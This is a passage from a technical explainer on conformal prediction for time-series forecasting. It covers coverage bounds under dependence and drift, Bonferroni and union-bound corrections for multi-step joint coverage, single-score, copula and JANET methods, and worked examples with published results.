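Even when the data are independent, forecasts that depend on past data can make the scores non-exchangeable. Suppose the island's daily peaks are independent draws from one distribution, and the software predicts that tomorrow's peak will equal today's. An unusually high peak of 600 MW then causes large errors both that day and the next. Scores on consecutive days are therefore dependent, and the standard proof no longer applies.

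If the forecaster uses the last L days and was trained on separate data, Barber and Pananjady's bound limits the coverage gap to (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ), where β now refers to the data themselves. For independent data, τ can be zero, so a forecaster that uses the past week and is calibrated on 500 days loses at most 7/494, or 1.4 percentage points. If the data are a moving average of order 10, τ can be 10 and the bound is 17/494, or 3.4 points. The real loss may be smaller, since using past days can also remove dependence from the errors.

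### EnbPI and SPCI

*Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) changes the method itself to suit time series. It introduces EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which trains a few dozen models, each on a random resample of the past. For each past day, EnbPI averages the forecasts of only the models that did not train on that day, and records the error. This gives an out-of-sample error for every past day without a separate calibration set. The ends of the interval are the new forecast plus two quantiles of the recent errors, which EnbPI chooses to make the interval as short as possible. As outcomes arrive, new errors replace the oldest ones, and the models need no retraining.

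The guarantee requires more than split conformal prediction does. Xu and Xie assume that each outcome is an unknown function of the inputs plus noise, and that the noise is independent and identically distributed throughout the recent window. They also allow strongly mixing noise, which is a weaker condition than β-mixing. In both cases, they assume that the forecaster comes close to the unknown function. Each observed error is the noise plus the forecaster's mistake, so past errors approximate the noise distribution only if the mistake is small. If the mistake doesn't shrink as the data grow, for instance because the models overfit, the coverage gap may never close. When the assumptions hold, coverage approaches the target for each value of the inputs, which no method can achieve without assumptions.

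Every EnbPI interval in a batch has the same width, whatever the latest errors were. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) introduced SPCI, which predicts the quantiles of the next error from the errors just before it, using a quantile random forest refitted at every step.

The gain can be large when errors carry over from one day to the next. With the two-day shocks described earlier, a fixed 90% interval misses 23% of the time after an error of two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 100 MW and demand today exceeded the forecast by 200 MW, a forest that had learned the pattern would give an interval for tomorrow's demand from 42 MW below the forecast to 242 MW above it. This interval is narrower than the fixed ±164.5 MW and still covers 90% of outcomes on such days. But SPCI's coverage depends on how well the forest has learned the pattern.

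Comparisons of EnbPI with split conformal prediction give mixed results. Oliveira and colleagues simulated a random walk around a ring of states and forecast it with random forests. Split conformal prediction covered 91.4% of outcomes with an average width of 0.34, while EnbPI covered 86.6% with an average width of 0.15. EnbPI's coverage over 500 consecutive forecasts fell well below the 90% target at times, and fifteen more simulated series led to the same conclusion. Some users might accept the lower coverage to get narrower intervals, but not those who need 90%.

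Stocker and colleagues found the opposite pattern for width. They generated 50 series of 900 points from each of several processes and forecast them with a linear regression on past values. On the stationary series, split conformal prediction and EnbPI both had coverage close to 90%, and EnbPI's intervals were the widest of any method tested. When the average of the series jumped by one standard deviation at the start of the test period, split conformal prediction's coverage fell to about 84%, while EnbPI, which kept replacing old errors with new ones, stayed near 90%. Conformal prediction with exponentially decaying weights also stayed near 90%, which is hard to explain because Stocker and colleagues describe it as reweighting a fixed set of errors, all from before the jump.

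### Can a forecaster check the bound?

No calculation on the company's past record can certify that the coverage gap is small, however long the record is. The swap distances, the drift rate ε and the mixing coefficient β(τ) are properties of the process that generates the data, and the company has only one record from that process. Suppose demand on two islands has followed the same process until tonight. Tomorrow the process continues on one island, while on the other a mine opens and demand doubles. Any calculation on the past records has the same chance of giving each answer on both islands, but coverage tomorrow is about 90% on the first and zero on the second.

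Barber and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and accept that the guarantee is meaningless when the bound is very large. They reply that users need only qualitative knowledge of how the data may change. For example, a company that expects gradual drift can choose decaying weights without knowing the rate of drift. They leave open whether a method could determine from the data if coverage is likely to hold.

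This argument justifies the weights well, but it gives weaker support for the coverage figure. A company that expects slow change can sensibly choose ρ = 0.99. If it then tells its regulator that it loses at most 2 percentage points of coverage, that claim depends on an assumed value of ε.

Mixing is also hard to check, and it fails for some very simple series. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give an example in which each value is the average of the previous value and a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. In binary, each step moves all the digits one place to the right and puts the new toss in front. The correlation with the past halves at every step, but a value a thousand steps later still contains today's value in its later digits, so the series never becomes independent of its past in the sense that mixing requires.

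Instead of mixing, Zhai and colleagues measure how much a later score would change if one past shock were different. This effect fades quickly in the coin-toss series. Their bound does not require mixing, but it is loose. With their estimate of the effect, it applies to the coin-toss series at a 90% target only with at least about 39,000 past errors, and with that many it still allows a coverage loss of 15 points. In a simulation of a closely related series, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 88.8% of outcomes with 32 past errors and 90.2% with 4,096.

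A company can at least compare its past intervals with what happened. Suppose intervals meant to hold 90% of the time held 85% of the time over the last few months. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the observed coverage would be √(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)), for n calibration days and m test days. When errors persist, misses cluster and the observed coverage varies more, so Zhai and colleagues estimate the standard error from blocks of consecutive days. In two simulated models where the size of the noise varied over time, the observed coverage varied 1.40 and 1.97 times as much as the formula implies. A test based on the formula gave false alarms 16% and 32% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

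For hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, observed coverage was about 91.2% against a target of 90%. A test that assumed exchangeability rejected the hypothesis of 90% coverage, but a test that allowed for dependence did not.

Such a test can be weak if dependence fades very slowly. In the most persistent series that Zhai and colleagues simulated, with more than a million calibration points and as many test points, the observed coverage was between 84.3% and 94.0% in 95% of runs. On a series like that, 85% coverage over a million forecasts would be no evidence that the method had failed. The test also assumes that the series is stationary, so it can't be used to detect the effect of the mine on the second island.

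## Covering a whole forecast path: the union bound and its cost

The bounds on the coverage gap apply to one interval at a time, but the power company schedules its plant for all 24 hours of the next day. If each hourly interval has 90% coverage, the company will see 2.4 misses a day on average.

Joint coverage is the probability that every interval in a group holds at once. For a forecast of H steps, with outcome Yₕ and interval Cₕ at step h, a joint guarantee has the form

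P(Yₕ ∈ Cₕ for every h from 1 to H) ≥ 1 − α.

Knowing that each hour has 90% coverage says very little about joint coverage, because that depends on how the misses fall:

- If all 24 intervals fail together, on one day in ten, joint coverage is 90%.
- If the hours miss independently of each other, joint coverage is 0.9²⁴, or 8%.
- If the misses spread out so that every day has two or three, joint coverage is zero.

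If each of H intervals misses with probability a, joint coverage is at most 1 − a and at least 1 − Ha (or zero, if that is negative). The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) identifies these limits as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds from the theory of joint distributions.

### The union bound and the allowance α/H

By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances:

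P(at least one miss) ≤ P(miss at step 1) + … + P(miss at step H).

To prove it, let N be the number of intervals in the path that miss.

1. The average of N is the sum of the separate miss probabilities. Averages add up in this way even when the misses depend on each other.
2. Whenever at least one interval misses, N is at least 1. The probability of at least one miss therefore can't exceed the average of N.

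For 24 intervals with 90% coverage, the miss probabilities sum to 2.4, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. For a useful bound, each interval has to miss less often. If each of the H steps may miss with probability at most α/H, the sum is at most H × α/H = α, and joint coverage is at least 1 − α. This is the Bonferroni correction. With this correction, the company needs 99.58% coverage for each hour to guarantee 90% for the day. In the survey's examples, a joint target of 95% requires 99% coverage per step over 5 steps and 99.75% over 20.

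The union bound also applies when the intervals cover different quantities instead of different time steps. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) forecasts the direction and length of the vector of an instrument's future movement. Two uncorrected intervals, each with coverage 1 − α, guarantee only 1 − 2α coverage for the whole vector, so the paper tests several corrections.

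### Conformal intervals for many series

Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, combined the Bonferroni correction with split conformal prediction. Their method needs many separate series, such as the records of many patients, and treats each whole series as one exchangeable unit. The forecaster is a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one value at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The method has four steps:

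1. Train the network on some of the series to forecast the next H values.
2. For each of n calibration series, record H absolute errors, one for each step.
3. For each step h, sort that step's n errors and take the ⌈(1 − α/H)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the margin qₕ.
4. For a new series, the interval at step h is the forecast plus or minus qₕ.

If the hospital with 99 earlier patients wants 90% joint coverage of a new patient's temperature over three days, each day's interval is allowed a 3.33% chance of missing. The margin for each day is then the 97th smallest of that day's 99 errors, compared with the 90th smallest for a single day. Each interval misses with probability at most 3/100, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 9%.

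At any fixed step, the new series' error is exchangeable with the n calibration errors for that step, so the interval misses with probability at most α/H. By the union bound, the probability of a miss at one or more of the H steps is at most α. This holds however the errors at different steps of one series depend on each other, for example when a forecast that fails for a patient on Monday often fails on Tuesday too.

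Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had the network produce all H forecasts at once, partly because they thought the guarantee required the forecasts to be independent given the network's state. The union bound holds without this independence, so a network that feeds each forecast back in as an input would have the same guarantee, although its errors might build up faster.

They tested the method on three sets of records with a joint target of 90%. The hospital data are white blood cell counts of patients on antibiotics. The EEG data are recordings of brain activity in healthy people who were looking at images. The COVID-19 data are daily case counts in British local authority districts. In the table, the last column gives the joint coverage that independent 90% intervals would have:

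| Data | Steps (H) | Calibration series | Joint coverage with α/H per step | Joint coverage with α per step | Independent 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 2 | 1,823 | 94.0% | 89.0% | 81% |
| EEG | 10 | 3,840 | 96.5% | 59.4% | 35% |
| COVID-19 | 50 | 100 | 89.7% | 55.5% | 0.5% |

Without the correction, the EEG intervals covered between 85.5% and 91.6% of outcomes at each step, but four paths in ten had at least one miss. Joint coverage was still much higher than it would be if errors were independent, so the misses must have clustered in certain series. On the hospital data, joint coverage was about as high as coverage on a single day, so when the interval missed a patient's outcome on one day, it usually missed on the other too.

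Reliable joint coverage made the intervals much wider. On the EEG data, the conformal method's intervals had an average width of 62, compared with 21 for a network that learned quantiles directly. But all ten of the network's intervals contained the true values at once only 48.0% of the time. On the COVID-19 data, the network's intervals were less than a fifth as wide as the conformal ones, and they all contained the true values at once only 15.0% of the time.

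In ten simulated settings with five steps and 1,000 calibration series, the conformal method had joint coverage between 90.6% and 94.6%. A competing jackknife method, which estimates how the forecasts would change if blocks of training data were missing, covered 97% or more in every setting. Its intervals were usually wider, in one case six times as wide. In one setting, however, it had both higher coverage (97.0% against 90.6%) and narrower intervals (a width of 33 against 41). That is weak evidence, because the jackknife method was so slow that Stankevičiūtė and colleagues ran it only once per setting.

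### Most of the extra width comes from the target

According to the survey, Bonferroni intervals are wide and very conservative because the correction assumes nothing about dependence between steps. This is true of some forecasts, but for many others almost any method would need intervals about as wide.

Ten independent 90% intervals all hold only 35% of the time. For all ten to hold 90% of the time, each one needs coverage of 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%. The Bonferroni correction gives each one 99%. A forecaster who knew that the errors were independent could therefore use the slightly larger allowance

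1 − (1 − α)^(1/H),

which is called the Šidák correction. For ten steps, it is 1.05% instead of 1%, and if the errors follow a bell curve, this makes the intervals less than 1% narrower. The surgical paper also tries this correction and notes that it assumes independence. At a 90% target, the Šidák allowance is never more than about 5% larger than α/H, however many steps there are.

The union bound is wasteful when the intervals tend to miss at the same time. Ten 99% intervals all contain the true values 90.4% of the time if their misses are independent, but 99% of the time if they always miss together. In the second case, 90% intervals would have been enough for 90% joint coverage.

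Most forecast paths lie in between. Suppose the errors at ten steps follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and every pair of steps has the same correlation. The next table gives the joint coverage of ten 99% intervals and the smallest margin that gives 90% joint coverage. The union bound's margin is 2.58 standard deviations whatever the correlation, while a single 90% interval needs 1.64.

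| Correlation between steps | Joint coverage of ten 99% intervals | Margin needed for 90% joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 96.9% | 2.08 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.64 |

At a correlation of 0.5, covering all ten steps requires intervals 49% wider than covering one step, and the union bound makes them 5% wider than necessary. At a correlation of 0.9, the union bound makes them 24% wider than necessary. Errors at neighbouring steps of a forecast can easily be this strongly correlated. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) explains that errors from the same starting point depend on each other because they propagate from step to step.

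The union bound counts every miss in a path, whereas the joint guarantee depends only on whether there was at least one. The slack is therefore the average number of misses per path after the first. On the EEG data, 3.5% of paths had a miss when each step had an allowance of 1%. If each step used its full allowance, there were 0.1 misses per path on average, so paths with a miss had about three on average.

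### Width and the tail of the errors

Dividing α among more steps moves the margin further into the tail of the error distribution. How much wider the interval becomes depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares the interval at one step of an H-step forecast with a single 90% interval, for three error distributions:

| Steps (H) | Allowance per step | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors of index 2 |
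|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 times as wide | 2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |

With α = 0.1, the tail of a Gaussian error distribution thins so fast that dividing the error allowance by 1,000 multiplies the margin by only 2.4. The tail of a Laplace distribution shrinks by the same factor with every extra megawatt, so its margin is proportional to ln(H/α), and each tenfold increase in H adds another single-step margin.

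For power-law errors of index 2, the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x². An error must be √H times as large to be H times as rare, so the interval width grows with the square root of the number of steps. With such errors, a joint guarantee over a long path is nearly useless. If the company's single-step margin were 165 MW, its margin for each of 100 steps would be 329 MW with Gaussian errors and 1,645 MW with power-law errors.

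These factors come on top of the usual growth of errors with the horizon.

More calibration data can't shrink these margins, because they reflect errors that really occur. A better forecaster can, and so can a score that separates calm days from stormy ones, because errors that mix the two have a heavier tail than the errors of either kind of day. But the separation has to be accurate. When Stankevičiūtė and colleagues divided each error by a second network's estimate of its size, the intervals became wider in all ten simulated settings, for example from 16.5 to 21.1 on average in one of them. They suggested that both networks were too noisy for the second one to learn the pattern of the errors.

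### How many series a finite interval needs

A single interval with miscoverage level α is finite if n ≥ 1/α − 1. With an allowance of α/H at each step, the condition becomes

n ≥ H/α − 1.

Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, tabulates this minimum for forecasts of different lengths:

| Steps (H) | Minimum n for 90% joint coverage | Minimum n for 95% joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 |
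| 12 | 119 | 239 |
| 24 | 239 | 479 |
| 52 | 519 | 1,039 |

Here n is the number of exchangeable units, each a complete path of H errors. The hospital can get 239 units from 239 patients. The power company has one long series, so its hourly forecasts for a whole day need 239 past days, and those days may not be exchangeable. A forecaster who predicts monthly sales for the coming year from one series would need 119 separate years. Overlapping years would supply more paths, but two that start a month apart share 11 of their 12 outcomes, so they are strongly dependent.

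As with a single interval, one unusual day can determine the width if the record has only the minimum length. For ten past errors to be at or above the margin at each hour, the company would need about 2,400 days of records, or more than six years.

The hospital and EEG experiments needed 19 and 99 calibration series and had more than enough. The COVID-19 experiment needed 499 and had 100. The published algorithm sets the margin for each of its 50 days to the ⌈0.998 × 101⌉-th, or 101st, smallest error. There were only 100 errors, so every interval should have been infinite, but Stankevičiūtė and colleagues reported an average width of 734.

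Researchers who later reused the method found that it gave infinite intervals on four of their own five datasets. They attributed the finite widths in the 2021 results to an implementation mistake, which had left the new series' unknown score out of the ranking. With that mistake, the margin is at most the largest of the 100 errors. A margin that large covers a new district with probability 100/101 at each step, so the union bound allows a miss somewhere in the path with probability up to 50/101. The guarantee is therefore at most 50.5%, not 90%. The measured 89.7% coverage has to come from errors that cluster strongly, and the theorem would not guarantee similar coverage if the errors clustered less.

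With 100 series, the union bound can guarantee 90% joint coverage for at most ten steps.

The COVID-19 test was also easier than a real forecast. The data for all districts covered the same dates, and the 50 days to be forecast began after Christmas 2020. The calibration used the network's errors on those 50 days in 100 districts, which would not have been available at Christmas. If the network had failed to predict a wave of infections everywhere, those errors would have widened the test intervals in advance. Each test set had only 80 districts, and coverage had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across runs.

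The EEG experiment has fewer exchangeable units than series. Its recordings came from only ten people, and each trial on each of 64 channels counted as a separate series. These series may be enough to forecast another trial with one of the same ten people. When the forecast is for a new person, the exchangeable units are people, and a ten-step forecast would need 99 of them.

Forecasters who use standard software may not notice that they have too little data. Lalakiya requested 90% intervals from eight calibration scores, one fewer than the minimum, in 14 ways using public functions in Python packages. Six rejected the request, three returned an infinite result with a warning, and five returned a finite interval without any warning. The forecasting package statsforecast used only two calibration scores by default, and its nominal 90% intervals covered 58.4% of the outcomes in 250 monthly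 series. These results are for particular releases, and some of the packages have since merged fixes.

The audit also examined a function in another package, sktime, that applies the Bonferroni correction across the horizon. In 7 of 14 test settings, the function had fewer scores than the H/α − 1 rule requires but still returned finite intervals. It also omitted the n + 1 correction, which made the intervals too narrow, and calibrated each step on errors from forecasts one step further ahead, which usually made them too wide. These two mistakes partly cancelled. For a one-step forecast, coverage was 96.7% with the wrong errors and 88.7% with the right ones. A user who checked only coverage would have concluded that the function worked. Lalakiya recommends that papers and packages also report the rank of the score that sets the margin, the calibration set size, and whether a finite interval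 is possible at that size.

### Small coverage gaps add up

So far, each step has kept its own guarantee. If drift or dependence adds a coverage gap Δ at each step, the miss probability there is at most α/H + Δ, and the union bound gives

P(at least one miss) ≤ α + HΔ.

A coverage gap of 2 percentage points at each of ten steps raises the bound on joint failure from 10% to 30%. Over 50 steps, the same gap pushes the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

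Two points is realistic for the bounds that statisticians have proved. For errors that share shocks over ten days, Barber and Pananjady's bound is 2.0 points with 500 past errors and 0.2 with 5,000. If these bounds held at every step of a ten-step forecast, the joint failure bound would be 30% with 500 errors and 12% with 5,000. Their bound does not depend on the coverage level.

Actual coverage gaps are usually smaller at stricter levels, but they can still double the failure rate. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW, and the forecasts start to run 50 MW low. A 90% interval then misses 14.2% of the time, and a 99% interval misses 2.0% of the time. The gap for the 99% interval is only one percentage point, but over ten steps it raises the union bound on joint failure from 10% to 20%. If the errors at different steps are independent, the actual joint failure rate rises from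 9.6% to 18.3%.

The term HΔ also comes from the union bound, so it too can be pessimistic. If a new mine raises demand at every hour, the day's intervals tend to fail together, and a joint failure counts once however many hours it affects. But a company that relies on this clustering has to know how its errors cluster under conditions it has not yet seen.

Forecasts further ahead also have older calibration data. As *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* points out, the error of a ten-day-ahead forecast is known only after ten days, so the newest usable error comes from a forecast made at least ten days earlier. When the data drift, Δ therefore tends to be larger at later steps.

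Decaying weights, the usual remedy for drift, make the intervals infinite when the allowance per step is too small. With a decay factor of 0.99, every interval is infinite at an allowance of 1% or less, so finite intervals can give a 90% joint guarantee over at most nine steps. A 24-step forecast needs a decay factor above 0.9958, which raises the effective sample size from 199 past errors to about 480 and makes the intervals slower to respond to a sudden change.

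*Conformal Multistep-Ahead Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Schlembach et al., 2025) bounds the joint miscoverage for several quantities over several steps when the data are not exchangeable. Each additional quantity adds an interval at every step. If the power company forecasts 24 hours for three regions, it has 72 intervals, so each is set at miscoverage level α/72 and the joint coverage can lose up to 72Δ.

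### Dividing α unevenly

The union bound guarantees joint coverage as long as the allowances add up to α, so the company could give the evening peak, when a shortage does the most damage, a smaller allowance than the hours after midnight. It has to choose the division, like the score, before it looks at the calibration errors.

An uneven division can also make the intervals narrower overall, but usually not by much. Suppose a forecast has two steps, tomorrow and a day next week, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 100 and 300 MW. Equal allowances of 5% give margins of 196 and 588 MW. The total width is smallest with allowances of 2.1% for tomorrow and 7.9% for next week, which give margins of about 231 and 527 MW and reduce the total by 3%. For Laplace and power-law errors with the same threefold difference in scale, the best division reduces the total width by about 4%.

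The narrower intervals need more data. Lalakiya gives the general condition n ≥ 1/a − 1, where a is the smallest allowance. The uneven division in the example needs at least 47 series, and the equal one needs 19.

Dividing the permitted miss probability unevenly across steps helps more when data are scarce, because each margin has to be one of the calibration errors. With n calibration series, using the largest error at a step as the margin gives a miss probability of at most 1/(n + 1), using the second largest gives at most 2/(n + 1), and so on. With 150 series, ten steps and a 90% joint target, an equal division allows 1.51/151 at each step. This has to be rounded down to 1/151, so every step uses its largest error, and the ten steps together use only 10/151, or 6.6%, of the permitted 10%. Giving five steps 2/151 and the other five 1/151 uses 9.9%. Half of the intervals become narrower,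 and the guarantee stays at 90%.

The same counting applies to the COVID-19 data. With 100 districts and a 90% joint guarantee, the forecaster can distribute ten units of 1/101 miscoverage probability among the 50 days. The guarantee could cover ten chosen days, such as every fifth day, and leave the other 40 without intervals.

Larger reductions in interval width have to come from the dependence between steps. One way to use it is to count only the first miss in each path. A path with any misses has exactly one first miss, so the probabilities of a first miss at each step sum exactly to the joint failure probability. A step with many repeat misses but few first misses could then have a narrower interval than the union bound allows.

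In *ConForME*, Galvão Lopes, Goubault and colleagues (2024) developed a method that uses the dependence within each series, and proved that it has joint coverage. In every experiment, on simulated and real data, its smallest, average and largest intervals over the horizon were narrower than those of the 2021 method, by up to 52%. The results suggested that the reduction would grow with longer horizons. Most of the 52% reduction probably comes from using the dependence, because uneven allowances alone narrowed the intervals by only 3 to 4% in the two-step example.

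Dividing α among H steps also requires the forecaster to fix H in advance. A hospital that doesn't know how long a patient will stay has no H to divide by, and the same problem arises in monitoring with no fixed end.

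## Replacing the union bound with one score for the whole path

A forecaster can give each path a single conformity score and calibrate that score at level α. This avoids the Bonferroni correction's need for H/α − 1 calibration paths and the unnecessary width it adds when errors are correlated.

### The largest scaled error

Suppose the power company forecasts the island's peak for each of the next three days, and its errors are typically 10 MW on the first day, 15 MW on the second and 20 MW on the third. One past forecast missed by 8, 24 and 10 MW. Dividing each error by its typical size gives 0.8, 1.6 and 0.5, and the path's score is the largest of these, 1.6. With fₕ for the forecast at step h and σₕ for the typical size of its error, the score is

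S = max over h of |Yₕ − fₕ| / σₕ.

Calibration then works as it does for a single outcome. The scores of the n past paths determine q, and the interval at step h is fₕ ± qσₕ. With 19 past paths and a 90% target, q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 2.2, the margins are 22, 33 and 44 MW.

The proof of joint coverage is short:

1. The largest of H numbers is at most q exactly when all of them are. So the new path's score is at most q exactly when every outcome lies in its interval.
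2. One fixed function turns each path into its score. If the past paths and the new one are exchangeable, their scores are too.
3. By the ranking argument for a single outcome, the new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. By step 1, this probability is the joint coverage.

The proof does not add up miss probabilities over the steps, so there is no need to divide α, and the errors within a path can depend on each other in any way. If no two scores are equal, joint coverage stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The Bonferroni correction has no such upper limit, so its intervals on the EEG data could reach 96.5% joint coverage at a 90% target.

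The margins are finite for any horizon if n ≥ 1/α − 1. For 50 steps and a 90% target, the company needs nine paths instead of 499. The COVID-19 experiment had 100 calibration districts, which were too few for finite Bonferroni intervals but would be enough here, with q equal to the 91st smallest score.

### Why the typical sizes need separate data

Errors usually grow with the horizon. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, point out that without scaling, the largest error would usually come from the last steps, and the first interval would be far too wide. Dividing each error by its typical size σₕ prevents this, but the σₕ have to come from data outside the calibration set.

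To see why, suppose the company has only one calibration path, wants 50% joint coverage, and uses that path's own errors as the typical sizes. Each scaled error on the path is then 1, so q is 1, and the intervals cover a new path only if its error is smaller than the calibration path's at every step. If the errors at different steps are independent, this happens 25% of the time with two steps and 0.1% of the time with ten. The two paths' scores are not exchangeable because only the calibration path was used to set the scale. With hundreds of calibration paths the effect is usually small, but the coverage proof still fails.

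The forecaster's errors on its training data can supply the typical sizes, even though training errors tend to be too small. If all are too small by the same factor, q grows by that factor and the intervals don't change. If the training errors understate the typical error at some steps more than at others, the intervals at those steps will be too narrow relative to the rest, but joint coverage still holds.

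### When the intervals become narrower

With enough calibration paths, the limit for the largest scaled error approaches the smallest common limit that gives joint coverage. For ten Gaussian errors and a 90% target, this is 2.56 standard deviations without correlation and 2.08 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 2.58 for the union bound. So if a company's hourly errors were independent, its intervals would be only slightly narrower than with the Bonferroni correction, provided it had enough data to use that correction.

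With little data, a single score also gives more stable margins. With 99 paths and ten steps, each Bonferroni margin is the largest of the 99 errors at that step. The limit on the single score is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Nine paths lie above that limit, so one extreme path has little effect on it.

### Choosing the weights by optimisation

Cleaveland and colleagues use weights instead of dividing by typical sizes. They multiply the error at each step h by a weight wₕ and take the largest result as the score, so the margin at step h is q/wₕ. Using some of the calibration paths, they find the weights, adding up to one, that minimize the 1 − α quantile of the scores on those paths. They then compute q from the remaining paths, so that the weights don't depend on the data used for q.

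Finding the weights is awkward because the problem contains a maximum inside a quantile. Cleaveland and colleagues turn it into a linear complementarity program, which is a linear program in which at least one variable in each of certain pairs must be zero. They prove that this version reaches the same optimal value as an exact version with yes-or-no variables. On their pedestrian data, solving it took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for the exact version.

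They intend the method for robots and vehicles that plan around moving objects, though they leave the planning itself to future work. Their first test used a neural network that predicts the positions of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They used 50 paths to find the weights and 596 to calibrate. The second test predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps. Joint coverage at a 95% target, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, was as follows:

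| | One weighted score | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 steps | 95.6% | 99.45% |
| F-16 altitude, 25 steps | 95.3% | 99.3% |

The weighted score also gave smaller regions, and the improvement was larger for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, which makes the regions grow more when α is divided among the steps.

In the F-16 test, using 400 of the 1,000 paths to find the weights, instead of 100, made the regions slightly smaller. It also left fewer paths for calibration, and the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

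Their criterion minimises q, not the total width. Since the margins are q/wₕ and the weights add up to one, this is equivalent to minimising the harmonic mean of the margins, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. Take a two-step forecast with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 100 and 300 MW. Dividing by the standard deviations gives margins of 195 and 585 MW at a 90% target. The optimal weights give about 170 and 770 MW, which cuts the first margin by about 25 MW but adds about 185 MW to the second. A company that wants a small total width could choose the weights to minimise it directly, again on separate paths.

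### Copulas

A copula describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from how each behaves alone. For a forecast path, it gives the probability that, at every step t, the error is below its uₜ quantile. With two steps and 95% levels, this probability lies between 90%, the union bound's worst case, and 95%, which it reaches when the errors always rise and fall together. A forecaster who knows the copula can therefore choose lower levels, and so narrower intervals, whenever the dependence is more favourable than the worst case.

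Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, estimate the copula from data. They use one calibration set to convert each error into a percentile among the errors at its step. On a second calibration set, they choose one percentile level per step so that at least a share 1 − α of the paths stay below the levels at every step, and the sum of the levels is as small as possible. In computing this share, they count the unknown new path as a miss.

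Sun and Yu compared their method with the Bonferroni correction at a 90% target. The table gives joint coverage, with the average area of the regions in parentheses (the volume for the drones, which move in three dimensions):

| | Copula | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drones, 10 steps | 90.0% (17.1) | 91.6% (32.2) |
| Simulated particles with more noise, 25 steps | 90.6% (5.27) | 94.5% (5.80) |
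| Vehicles in traffic, 30 steps | 90.2% (127) | 98.8% (397) |

The vehicle result is the most convincing, since the Bonferroni regions covered almost every path. The radius of the regions fell by about 43%, a smaller difference than the areas suggest. The drone volumes varied a great deal between the three runs. In the main comparison on simulated particles with less noise, the area is 1.08 for the copula and 1.97 for Bonferroni. According to an appendix, however, the two figures come from different types of network, and the Bonferroni area is 1.2 with the type used for the copula. Most of the apparent gain there probably comes from the choice of network.

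Sun and Yu also state a theorem that guarantees joint coverage of 1 − α, but their proof has a gap. It treats a vector of percentiles as if it could be ranked like a single score. But the search chooses a separate level for each step on the same paths that calibrate them, so different paths can determine the limits at different steps. With one path in the second calibration set, two independent steps and a 50% target, the chosen levels are that path's own percentiles. A new path stays below both only about 25% of the time. The shortfall fades as the number of paths grows relative to the number of steps.

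Using the same level at every step restores the guarantee, because each path's score is then its largest percentile and the proof for a single score applies. Sun and Yu tried this version on five datasets and found no significant difference from separate levels, which gave smaller regions on three datasets and larger regions on two. A common level is nearly the same method as the largest scaled error, with percentiles in place of typical sizes. It can suit errors whose tails have different shapes at different steps, because a percentile takes the whole distribution into account.

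The gap may matter when data are scarce. With 100 calibration districts, Sun and Yu's COVID-19 intervals fell short of 90% coverage in one trial out of three. *JANET* (English, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate test on ten-day COVID-19 forecasts, in which the copula method's coverage was 85.0% and 78.75% with two kinds of network. The test had only 80 districts, so the standard error is more than three percentage points.

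### Allowing a few misses

Some users can tolerate an occasional miss. If the power company has a battery that can cover any one hour of shortage, it can tolerate a miss in one of the 24 hourly intervals. For such users, English and colleagues use the K-th largest scaled error in each path as the score. The K-th largest error is at most q exactly when fewer than K errors exceed q. Calibrating this score therefore guarantees that K or more misses occur with probability at most α. K = 1 gives the usual joint guarantee, and K = 2 allows one miss.

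If up to K − 1 misses are allowed, the single score has a clear advantage even when errors are independent. If each of H intervals misses with probability a, the average number of misses is Ha, so the chance of K or more is at most Ha/K. This extension of the union bound keeps that chance below α by letting each interval miss with probability Kα/H. For ten steps with Gaussian errors, K = 2 and a 90% target, that probability is 2% and the limit is 2.33 standard deviations. If the errors are also independent, using the second-largest scaled error as the score lowers the limit to 1.92. But if all ten scaled errors are always equal, the intervals all miss together or not at all, and allowing one miss doesn't narrow them.

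English and colleagues tested their method, JANET, on 1,000 simulated series in which each value depended on the two before it. For 24 steps and a 90% target, they obtained:

| | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| JANET, no miss allowed | 87.9% | 11.40 |
| JANET, one miss allowed | 89.4% | 9.74 |
| JANET, two misses allowed | 88.7% | 8.56 |
| Bonferroni, no miss allowed | 88.3% | 10.94 |

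Allowing one miss narrowed the intervals by 15%, and allowing two narrowed them by 25%. When no miss was allowed, JANET's intervals were slightly wider than the Bonferroni ones. English and colleagues based the Bonferroni intervals on bootstrap resampling instead of calibration scores. At six steps, JANET's intervals were narrower, with a width of 7.44 compared with 7.73 for Bonferroni.

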